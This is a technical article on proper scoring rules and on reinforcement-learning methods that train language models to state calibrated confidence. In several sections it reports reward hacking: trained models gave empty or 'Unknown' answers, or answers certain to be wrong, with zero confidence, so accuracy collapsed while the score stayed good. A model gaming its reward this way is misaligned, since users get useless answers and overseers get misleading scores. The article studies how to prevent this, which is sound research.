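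calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the base rate, so it is larger when the forecasts separate risky days from safe ones. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and no forecaster can reduce it. In the river town, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

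| Forecast on the two kinds of day | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 35% (honest) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| 12% and 28% (hedged) | 0.0049 | 0.0225 | 0.1424 |
| 20% every day (base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 0% every day (flat "no") | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 1% and 90% (overconfident) | 0.1521 | 0.0225 | 0.2896 |

The uncertainty term in Murphy's split depends on the questions, so a Brier score means little without the base rate. A score of 0.10 is good for events that happen half the time, since always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25. For events that happen 5% of the time, 0.10 is worse than the 0.0475 earned by always forecasting the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's split from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

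The Brier scores in the table rank the forecasters differently from the river town's costs. The overconfident forecaster has the worst Brier score but adds nothing to the town's costs, while the hedged forecaster comes second but raises them by a third. Explaining this difference requires knowing whose costs the Brier score measures.

### Averaging one user's loss over all thresholds

A user who loses c by acting needlessly and 1 − c by failing to act when the event comes has decision threshold c, because the threshold formula gives c/(c + (1 − c)) = c. Levinstein shows that any choice between two actions can be put into this form by subtracting whatever the user would lose in any case, then dividing by the sum of the two remaining losses. The river town's cFP of 1 and cFN of 9 sum to 10, which represents the stakes, and dividing by 10 gives losses of 0.1 and 0.9.

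Now imagine that users with every threshold from 0 to 1, in equal numbers, receive the same forecast q. Those with thresholds below q act, and the rest do not. If the event does not happen, everyone who acted has lost c, and the average loss over all users is

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2.

If the event happens, everyone who did not act has lost 1 − c, and the average is

∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

Both results are half the Brier score. For example, if the forecast is 35% and the day is dry, 35% of users have acted needlessly and lost 0.175 each on average. Averaged over all users, the loss is 0.061, or half of 0.35². *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles all the losses in the same calculation, which gives the Brier score itself.

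The same approach shows why an honest report is best. If the event has probability p, a user with threshold c loses c(1 − p) on average by acting and (1 − c)p by not acting. The first loss minus the second is c − p, so users with thresholds below p should act and the others should not. A forecast of exactly p leads every user to the better choice. If the forecaster reports some other number q, users with thresholds between p and q make the wrong choice and each lose an extra |c − p| on average, while the other users' choices stay the same. These extra losses add up to (q − p)²/2, half the penalty in the two-line proof.

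This explains the disagreement over the river town, whose threshold is 10%. The overconfident forecaster mostly harms users with thresholds between 35% and 90%, who act on half of all days but should never act. These users account for more than 99% of its calibration error, and the town is not one of them. The hedged forecaster harms far fewer users, but they include those with thresholds between 5% and 12%, such as the town.

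Discrimination has a similar interpretation. Compared with the base rate, honest forecasts of 5% and 35% help only users whose thresholds lie between them, since other users make the same decision every day either way. The saving is largest, at 0.075 a day, for a user with a threshold of 20%, and shrinks to zero at thresholds of 5% and 35%. Averaged over all users, it is 0.01125 a day, exactly half the discrimination in the table.

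### Changing the weights

The Brier score weights every threshold equally, but a developer may care more about some users because there are more of them or their stakes are higher. Each set of weights produces its own score, and the argument for honesty still holds because no user gains from a false report and no weight is negative. Weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score. The average becomes ∫₀^q 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q) if the event does not happen, and ∫_q^1 1/c dc = −ln q if it does.

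| Weight on threshold c | Loss if the event does not happen | Loss if it happens | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q²/2 | (1 − q)²/2 | Half the Brier score |
| 1/(c(1 − c)) | −ln(1 − q) | −ln q | Log score with the sign reversed |
| 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2) | 1 − (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 minus the spherical score |
| All on c = 0.5 | 0.5 if q is above 0.5 | 0.5 if q is below 0.5 | Half the error rate |

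Under the log score, a threshold of 1% has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. A user with threshold c loses 1/c when the event happens and they haven't prepared. This loss is 1,000 at a threshold of 0.1% and grows without limit as the threshold approaches zero, which is why the log score has no maximum penalty. In Levinstein's example of a house fire, someone deciding how much to pay for insurance needs to know whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, so the log weights suit that range. But the same person would act identically at one in a million and one in ten million, where the log weights are still rising as the threshold falls. The spherical score gives the most weight to middle thresholds, with 2.8 times as much at 50% as at 0% or 100%.

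*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probabilities, checks the result for the log score in simulations. It measures how far each method falls short of an ideal forecaster, first directly by the log score and then by adding up the extra losses from decisions over all thresholds. The two calculations agree to four decimal places. In one simulated setting, both give a shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round for averaging the forecasts.

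The last row of the table covers the hit rate, which puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5. The score is then half the share of forecasts that favoured the wrong outcome. Scoring by hit rate therefore amounts to scoring by the decision loss of a user for whom a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad. It is proper but not strictly proper, because that user acts the same way on any forecast on the same side of 0.5 as the honest one. The confidence targets discussed earlier also put all the weight on one threshold, but the developer chooses that threshold.

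*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that a strictly proper score must give weight to every part of the range of thresholds, and it uses two parameters (the "beta family") to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer knows that every user has a threshold between 5% and 20% and averages over that range only. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the resulting score is proper but not strictly proper. The score treats any forecast above 20% as 20%, so a model could say 90% on the 35% days without penalty. None of the intended users would be worse off, but the forecast would mislead anyone with a higher threshold who relied on it.

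These examples are cases of a general theorem that every proper score for yes-or-no events, apart from a few technical exceptions, is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the result to work from 1966, which Schervish generalised in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), David Hand later rediscovered it. Hand also used it to examine the AUC, a common measure of discrimination. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. For calibrated forecasts, it also amounts to an average over users, with weights that the 2025 paper describes as undesirable.

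Leonard Savage had described the same family of scores in 1971 using a curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, set out both versions. Draw a curve φ over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that never bends downwards, and draw its tangent at the forecast q. The penalty is the vertical gap between curve and tangent at the outcome, 0 or 1:

S(q, y) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q).

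Setting φ(q) = q² gives the Brier score. The weight on each threshold is the second derivative of φ, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. For the hit rate, φ consists of two straight lines that meet at 0.5. All forecasts on the same side of 0.5 have the same tangent, so they get the same score.

### When proper scores disagree

Because proper scores weight decisions differently, they can rank the same two honest, perfectly calibrated forecasters differently. Suppose a second forecaster in the river town uses another source of evidence. It states 65% on one day in ten and 15% on the other nine, and both match the observed frequencies. The table compares it with the original honest forecaster.

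| | States 5% or 35% | States 15% or 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.423 | −0.445 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 83% |
| Daily cost, river town (threshold 0.10) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Daily cost, neighbouring town (threshold 0.50) | 2.00 | 1.85 |

The two forecasters have equal Brier scores. The original forecaster has the better log score because it separates days at the low thresholds, which the log score weights heavily, while the newcomer has the better hit rate. Each forecaster helps one town and is no more useful to the other than the base rate. A developer selecting a model by Brier score would have no reason to prefer either, although the choice changes the river town's costs by a third.

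Plotting the average loss at every threshold avoids committing to a set of weights. Dimitriadis and his co-authors call this plot a Murphy curve. They double the losses, so the height of the curve at 0.5 is the error rate and the area under it is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score and for every user. They apply this to four sets of one-day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. NOAA's forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean Space Weather Agency's throughout, so they were the better choice for any user. The Korean forecasts beat a set from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but the Korean set's log penalty was infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to what then happened.

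### Every decision problem gives a proper score

Conversely, any decision under uncertainty, with any number of possible actions, yields a proper scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) score a forecast by the user's loss after taking the action that would be best if the forecast were right. This score is proper because the true probability leads the user to the action with the lowest expected loss, so no other forecast can do better on average.

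Suppose the river town can also put up half its barriers, which costs 0.30 and halves the loss from a flood to 5. Doing nothing is now best below a 6% chance of flooding, half the barriers are best between 6% and 14%, and full protection is best above 14%. The town's costs give a proper score with equal weight on these two thresholds and none elsewhere. Training on this score would not reward a model for distinguishing 20% from 90%. If the town could choose barriers of any height, its thresholds could cover a whole range of probabilities, and the score would distinguish between all the forecasts in that range.

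A decision can reproduce the Brier score exactly. In one of Levinstein's examples, someone can buy a ticket that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. A person with forecast q buys whenever the price is below 2q dollars. If the event doesn't happen, their average loss over all possible prices is q² dollars. If it does happen, the average profit they miss by not buying at higher prices is (1 − q)² dollars.

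These results assume, as Levinstein states explicitly, that neither the forecast nor the user's action changes the probability of the event. The assumption holds for river barriers, which limit the damage without changing whether the water rises. It fails for a forecast of a bank run that leads depositors to withdraw their money.

The connection also gives calibration a practical meaning. Foster and Hart show that the calibration error under a score derived from a decision equals the user's regret, the amount the user could have saved by choosing, in hindsight, the best single action for each value of the forecast. In the river town, the hedged forecaster says 12% on days when floods come 5% of the time. The town pays 1 for protection on those days, when going unprotected would cost an expected 0.50. Half of all days are like this, so the town's regret averages 0.25 a day.

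Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error under the Brier score goes to zero, every user has no regret in the long run, provided the users' possible losses are bounded. The guarantee is weaker for forecasters that are only nearly calibrated, because the bound on regret depends on the square root of the calibration error, so halving the bound means cutting the error to a quarter. The hedged forecaster's calibration error is only 0.0049, yet it comes with a regret of 0.25 a day.

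### Training on the averaged reward

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* uses this averaging to train a language model. Its first method, described earlier, put a random confidence target in each prompt and failed. Its second method omits the target. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and the program calculates the reward the model would have earned at every target t by answering if p was at least t and abstaining otherwise.

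At each target t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so t is the confidence threshold for answering. With all targets weighted equally, a model that states confidence p earns an average of 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. This equals the correctness reward (1 or 0) minus the Brier score of p. A model that reports its true chance of being right, r, earns r² on average, so stating its confidence honestly and finding better answers both increase its reward.

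The researchers, led by Jiayun Wu, also tried weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off near 0 and 1, which gives a reward based on the log score. A third method needed no stated confidence and used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic learns by minimising its squared error against whether the answer is right, which in effect trains it on the Brier score, and its final prediction can serve as a confidence.

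Wu's team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 100 very hard problems in BeyondAIME. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of the ECE. The last column gives the Brier score, calculated from Murphy's formula, that the model would have received if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for constant confidence |
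|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Averaged reward, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| Averaged reward, log weights | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Confidence taken from the critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.237 |

After training for correctness alone, the model would have more than halved its Brier score by always stating 36% confidence. Training with the averaged reward brought the Brier score well below that of a constant confidence, with no loss of accuracy. Discrimination also improved, with the AUC rising from 0.786 to 0.902. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, got 68.0% of the problems right, but its Brier score of 0.208 was only slightly better than the 0.218 it would have earned by always stating 68%.

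The choice of weights had roughly the effect the theory predicts. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, equal weights gave a lower calibration error than log weights (0.032 against 0.075). Log weights, which emphasise the strictest and most lenient targets, gave a larger gain in the ratio of right to wrong answers across all targets (1.320 against 1.153 on a log scale).

Wu's team has mixed evidence for its view that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. Without further training, the model trained with equal weights had a calibration error of 0.459 on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, compared with 0.821 for the original model and 0.451 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Training had therefore removed nearly half of the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, but the trained model was still severely overconfident. It answered only 5.8% of the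 questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 6% would have had a much better Brier score, about 0.055 instead of 0.341.

The team also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, although the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. One version multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence for the whole answer. This allows individual steps to stay overconfident, since ten steps at 80% give only 11% overall. Using the lowest confidence instead works better, because the model then has to identify a weak step. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the AUC was 0.788 with the lowest confidence and 0.741 with the product.

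Training on one target at a time remains a reasonable alternative to averaging over all targets. He et al., who got the method with targets in the prompt to work, compared it with training on the averaged reward. For each target t, they gave 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then averaged the points over ten targets. The averaged reward scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 to 0.261). Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither approach has a clear lead.

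He and colleagues also noticed that the model trained on the averaged reward stated all its confidences in tenths, though the prompt did not require it. A flood forecaster with the same habit would report both a 6% and a 14% chance as 10%, and the river town, whose threshold is 10%, could not tell whether to put up its barriers.

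## Adding a confidence score to the correctness reward

Under a proper score, a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its honest probability, provided someone else has fixed the event. In the river town, the model must forecast whether the water will pass four metres and can't choose an easier question. But many questions let the model choose the answer it will be scored on. Suppose the town asks which of its ten bridges will flood first, and the model must name one and state its confidence. If its best candidate has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it instead names a bridge in another country and states 0%, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0. In general, an honest answer with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than any uncertain answer.

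Models learn this trick. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on the Brier score alone after it had already been trained to answer questions correctly. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which brought its Brier score, calibration error and accuracy to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports the same collapse with the Brier and log scores on four datasets, where accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

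### Correctness minus squared error

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence q. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², as in the reward that Wu's team derived by averaging over confidence targets. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

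p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

If the forecaster reports its confidence honestly, the second term is zero and the expected reward is p², which is highest for the most likely answer. Naming the bridge with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average, while naming a foreign bridge earns nothing because it has no chance of being correct.

The log score breaks this. With honest confidence, correctness plus the log score gives an expected reward of

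p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This expected reward is 0 at p = 0 but about −0.19 at p = 0.5. It is lowest at p = 0.27 and stays negative until p is about 0.65, so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more on average than one whose probability of being correct is between 0 and about 0.65. The table gives the expected reward of an honest model under several combinations.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
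|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Correctness + log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 2 × correctness − Brier | 0 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves a simple test for any reward that makes honest confidence the best report. Under such a reward, better answers never earn less as long as a right answer with confidence 0 earns at least as much as a wrong answer with confidence 0. RLCR only just passes, since both earn 0. If the developer doubles the Brier term, the right answer earns −1 and the reward fails. The log score's penalty has no limit, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough to pass unless the developer also keeps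 confidence away from 0.

The same paper tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. With the doubled Brier term, a model should prefer an answer that is sure to be wrong whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. On a modified version of HotpotQA, this reward gave 53.0% accuracy on easy questions, compared with 62.7% under correctness-only training, and 9.6% on hard questions, compared with 21.0%. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. RLCR's reward kept accuracy within about two percentage points of correctness-only training at every difficulty on all four datasets.

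A reward that fails the test can lead to gaming on one task and not on another. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model saw up to five past draws from five options and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Under the log version of the reward, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time. Under RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, though, a model trained with the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming.

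### What RLCR changed

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers had removed both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, one from another third, and neither from the rest, so the model often had to work with incomplete evidence. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score.

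The researchers trained one comparison model with a reward for correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to estimate whether each of the comparison model's answers was right. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions that came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and averages over six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

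| Training | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUC | Other sets: right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the model's stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on almost every answer. Its AUC of 0.50 means that its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its ECE of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if its stated confidence were always 100%. It was better calibrated than the untrained model on HotpotQA only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The overconfident model still looked well calibrated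 on one of them, CommonsenseQA, because every method got about 90% of the questions right.

RLCR lost 0.9 points of accuracy on HotpotQA but removed nearly all the calibration error. It was only modestly good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy would have scored 0.235 by always stating 62%. On unfamiliar subjects, its probabilities were still off by 21 points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right. When the researchers sampled many answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct one, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but above 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

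Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113. Asking the correctness-trained model to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The benefit of RLCR varied between models. OLMo-2 had an ECE of 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR, while the ECE for Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. For both models, accuracy differed by no more than a point between the two kinds of training.

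Damani and colleagues also trained models on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. On average across three maths datasets, the model trained only for correctness got 72.9% of answers right with an ECE of 0.26, while the RLCR model got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.10. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. To improve the written analyses, the researchers first showed the model 500 examples from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. This raised RLCR's AUC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

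### Open-ended forecasts

Many questions about future news have possible answers that nobody can list in advance. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster on about 52,000 such questions, which they generated automatically from news articles. One example is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. OpenForecaster gives one answer and a confidence score, and another language model checks whether the answer matches what happened.

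The Brier score for many outcomes adds up the squared errors over all of them. Chandak and colleagues apply it by assuming that the forecaster gives every answer except its own a probability of zero. The penalty is then (1 − q)² for a right answer, and q² for a wrong answer plus 1 for the true answer it missed. Subtracting these penalties from 1 gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is RLCR's reward. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is false when the forecaster has other candidates in mind. Someone weighing three likely prime ministers would want a probability for each.

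They compared three rewards using Qwen3-8B and 207 questions from July 2025. Their "Brier score" reward uses RLCR's formula, which already includes a reward for correctness, so their "accuracy + Brier" reward counts correctness twice. Training on accuracy alone gave a negative average score on the RLCR formula, worse than stating 0% confidence every time. RLCR's reward improved both accuracy and the score. Counting correctness twice raised accuracy further without lowering the score.

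The difference was largest on hard questions. With RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% when correctness counted twice. This is hedging if the model has a candidate answer, because a user learns more from a guess with an honest 5% confidence than from "Unknown".

RLCR's reward favours an honest guess over "Unknown" only slightly, by 0.0025 at p = 0.05. A small error in confidence can reverse this, because the expected reward for stating q is q(2p − q), which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that gives 15% confidence when its chance is 5% loses 0.0075 on average and would do better by answering "Unknown". With correctness counted twice, the same overconfident guess earns 0.0425 on average. The model can therefore keep guessing while it learns how confident to be, and training can reinforce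 the guesses that turn out to be right. Honest confidence still maximises the expected reward, because the extra correctness reward does not depend on q.

For the final system, Chandak and colleagues counted correctness twice on open-ended questions but used the Brier score alone on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A yes-or-no question fixes the event, so the reward doesn't need to guard against answers that are certain to be wrong. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model scored better on the RLCR formula than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, although several large models were more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter model's calibration also improved on general science and factual questions.

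When asked which agency handles replacement driving licences in Northern Ireland, the model named the wrong one both before and after training, but its confidence fell from 70% to 20%. On another question, training replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model first gave Zohran Mamdani a 60% chance of becoming the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York, but after training it named Andrew Cuomo, with 40% confidence.

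### Forecasting how fast a program will run

When the possible outcomes are known, a model can state a probability for each. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to forecast the speed of kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Engineers searching for a faster kernel may test thousands of candidates, and compiling and timing each one is slow. The model reads a candidate's code and divides its probability among eight ranges of speed relative to a reference kernel. The ranges cover every kernel that runs correctly, so the model can't earn a good score by naming an impossible outcome.

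Khan and colleagues compared three rewards. The first gave 1 if the model's predicted range was correct. The second added 1 minus the Brier score over all eight ranges. The third instead added 1 minus the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities and so penalizes near misses less. If the true range is the fourth, the ranked penalty is 1/7 when all the probability is on the fifth and 4/7 when it is all on the eighth. The Brier penalty is 1 in both cases.

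The table shows the results on 480 kernels. "Speed recovered" measures how close an engineer would come to the fastest kernel by timing only the candidates that the model ranked highest, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of candidates. "Forecast error" is the average gap between the measured speedup and the speedup implied by the model's most likely range, in multiples of the reference speed.

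| Reward | ECE | Speed recovered | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.441 | 82.9% | 0.643 |
| Correctness | 0.410 | 81.6% | 0.761 |
| Correctness and ranked score | 0.416 | 81.8% | 0.743 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.335 | 84.9% | 0.773 |

Adding the Brier score produced the best calibration, though an ECE of 0.335 is still poor. It also gave the best ranking of candidates, but the gain of about 2 points is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the untrained model (3.9 points). The ranked score brought no clear advantage over correctness alone, which surprised the researchers because the ranked score accounts for the order of the ranges.

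Forecast error rose under all three rewards. This error depends only on the most likely range in each forecast, but an engineer ranking candidates by expected speed uses the whole distribution. A model can therefore become more useful for ranking while its single best guess gets worse. An engineer also needs to know which forecasts to trust. After training on correctness alone, higher confidence no longer reliably meant a smaller error. With the Brier term, error fell almost steadily as confidence rose, and more steadily than before training.

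Khan and colleagues then used the Brier-trained model in a real search. For each kernel it timed, the search generated four candidates and kept the one the model ranked highest. With the same number of timings as an ordinary search, it found faster kernels on three of six tasks, roughly tied on one, and ended 5% and 7% behind on the other two. They did not run the search with an untrained model ranking the candidates, so the result does not show how much the reward contributed.

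### Whether the two terms conflict

In 2026, several groups reported that RLCR's reward can lower accuracy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues used it to train agents that search Wikipedia for answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 43.1% under a correctness-based reward and 22.3% under RLCR's, while the ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091. The researchers call this reward hacking and attribute it to the fact that right and wrong answers receive the same reward when the stated confidence is zero.

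The model's initial overconfidence probably made this worse. Before training, the search agent got 34.3% of these questions right and stated about 90% confidence on those it got wrong. At that accuracy, a model that always states 90% confidence gets an average reward of −0.19. Answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 raises the reward to zero. Stating an honest 34% would raise it to 0.12, but the model must first learn to do that. Initial overconfidence does not determine the outcome, though. The 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained was just as overconfident at the start, and it learned to lower its confidence without losing accuracy.

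Xuan and colleagues tried two remedies. Cutting the weight on the Brier term to one third raised the 3B model's accuracy to 44.5%. A "margin" reward, which gives any right answer at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0, raised it to 45.5%. With its two calibration weights set to 1, the margin reward is the same as OpenForecaster's reward.

These results don't contradict the proof about RLCR's reward. Accuracy minus the Brier score gives the average reward a model would earn under RLCR, and agents trained with the margin reward scored higher on this measure than agents trained on RLCR's reward in seven of nine comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Training on RLCR's reward had therefore settled on behaviour that scored poorly even on that reward. However, the 3B model trained with the margin reward kept answering on Natural Questions but remained badly overconfident. Its Brier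 score was 0.303, worse than the 0.248 it would have got by always stating 45.5%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is built into the training process. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are more often right. Rewarding right answers then also reinforces confident responses, which raises average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that under these two assumptions, the direction of change that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration.

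The proof applies to the next training step, not to the best final behaviour. When two objectives favour partly opposing changes, some step can usually still improve both, such as giving the same answers with lower stated confidence. The conflict also fades as the model becomes calibrated, because a calibrated model has no excess confidence to remove.

In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, the effect on accuracy varied between tasks. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, correctness-only training gave 60.4% accuracy, or 57.4% when the model also had to state a confidence. RLCR gave 56.5%, so most of the gap came from asking for a confidence. Among the models that stated one, RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two from AIME (32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 problems). It was also less accurate on all three programming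 sets, falling from 32.0% to 26.7% on one.

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, which applies the correctness reward only to the words of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the stated confidence. A good confidence score then can't reward a wrong answer, so the model has no incentive to give answers that are certain to be wrong. DCPO got 60.8% of the maths problems right with an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. When the researchers merged the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

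DCPO uses the distance-based confidence reward mentioned earlier, which is not proper. Its target mixes the answer's correctness with the average correctness of the group. For example, if half the group's answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. A model that thinks its answer is 60% likely to be right then maximizes its expected reward by stating 75%.

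Damani and colleagues also tried one way of separating the rewards with a proper score, but it did not help. They first trained a model for correctness, then applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but the ECE of 0.08 and AUC of 0.53 were both worse than with RLCR. They suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point.

A later proposal changes how the model reports its confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, find that models trained with RLCR or DCPO use only a handful of confidence values, so right and wrong answers often get the same one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from values the model happens to write. If a model never writes 35%, training cannot reward it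 for doing so, even when 35% would have scored better. Random variation in the stated number also adds to the Brier score. For the same answer, stating 30% half the time and 70% the other half adds 0.04 to the average score compared with always stating 50%.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and measures confidence as the model's probability of producing one rather than the other. This score can be any number between 0 and 1, and it is not random once the model has written its response. Training can also adjust the score directly, by calculating how a small change in the model's weights would change the squared error, while the correctness reward continues to train the answer. In their tests on maths and programming, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

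## How reinforcement learning can distort a proper score

Unlike CREDO, most forecasting systems have the model write its probability as text, so the training algorithm must turn each probability's score into changes to the model's weights. Because of how the standard form of GRPO does this, an honest probability is no longer the model's best response, even under a proper scoring rule.

### From scores to updates

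GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same question, often 4 to 16. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and, in the standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation to put all questions on a common scale. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the algorithm makes every word of that attempt more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative), with larger advantages producing proportionally stronger changes.

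All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose that on one of the river town's 35% days, three attempts produce forecasts of 33%, 35% and 37%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows each forecast's advantage before the division for both outcomes, then its average over the two outcomes with and without the division.

| Forecast | If the flood comes | If the day stays dry | Average | Average with division |
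|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.0261 | +0.0139 | −0.0001 | +0.36 |
| 35% | +0.0003 | +0.0003 | +0.0003 | +0.02 |
| 37% | +0.0259 | −0.0141 | −0.0001 | −0.38 |

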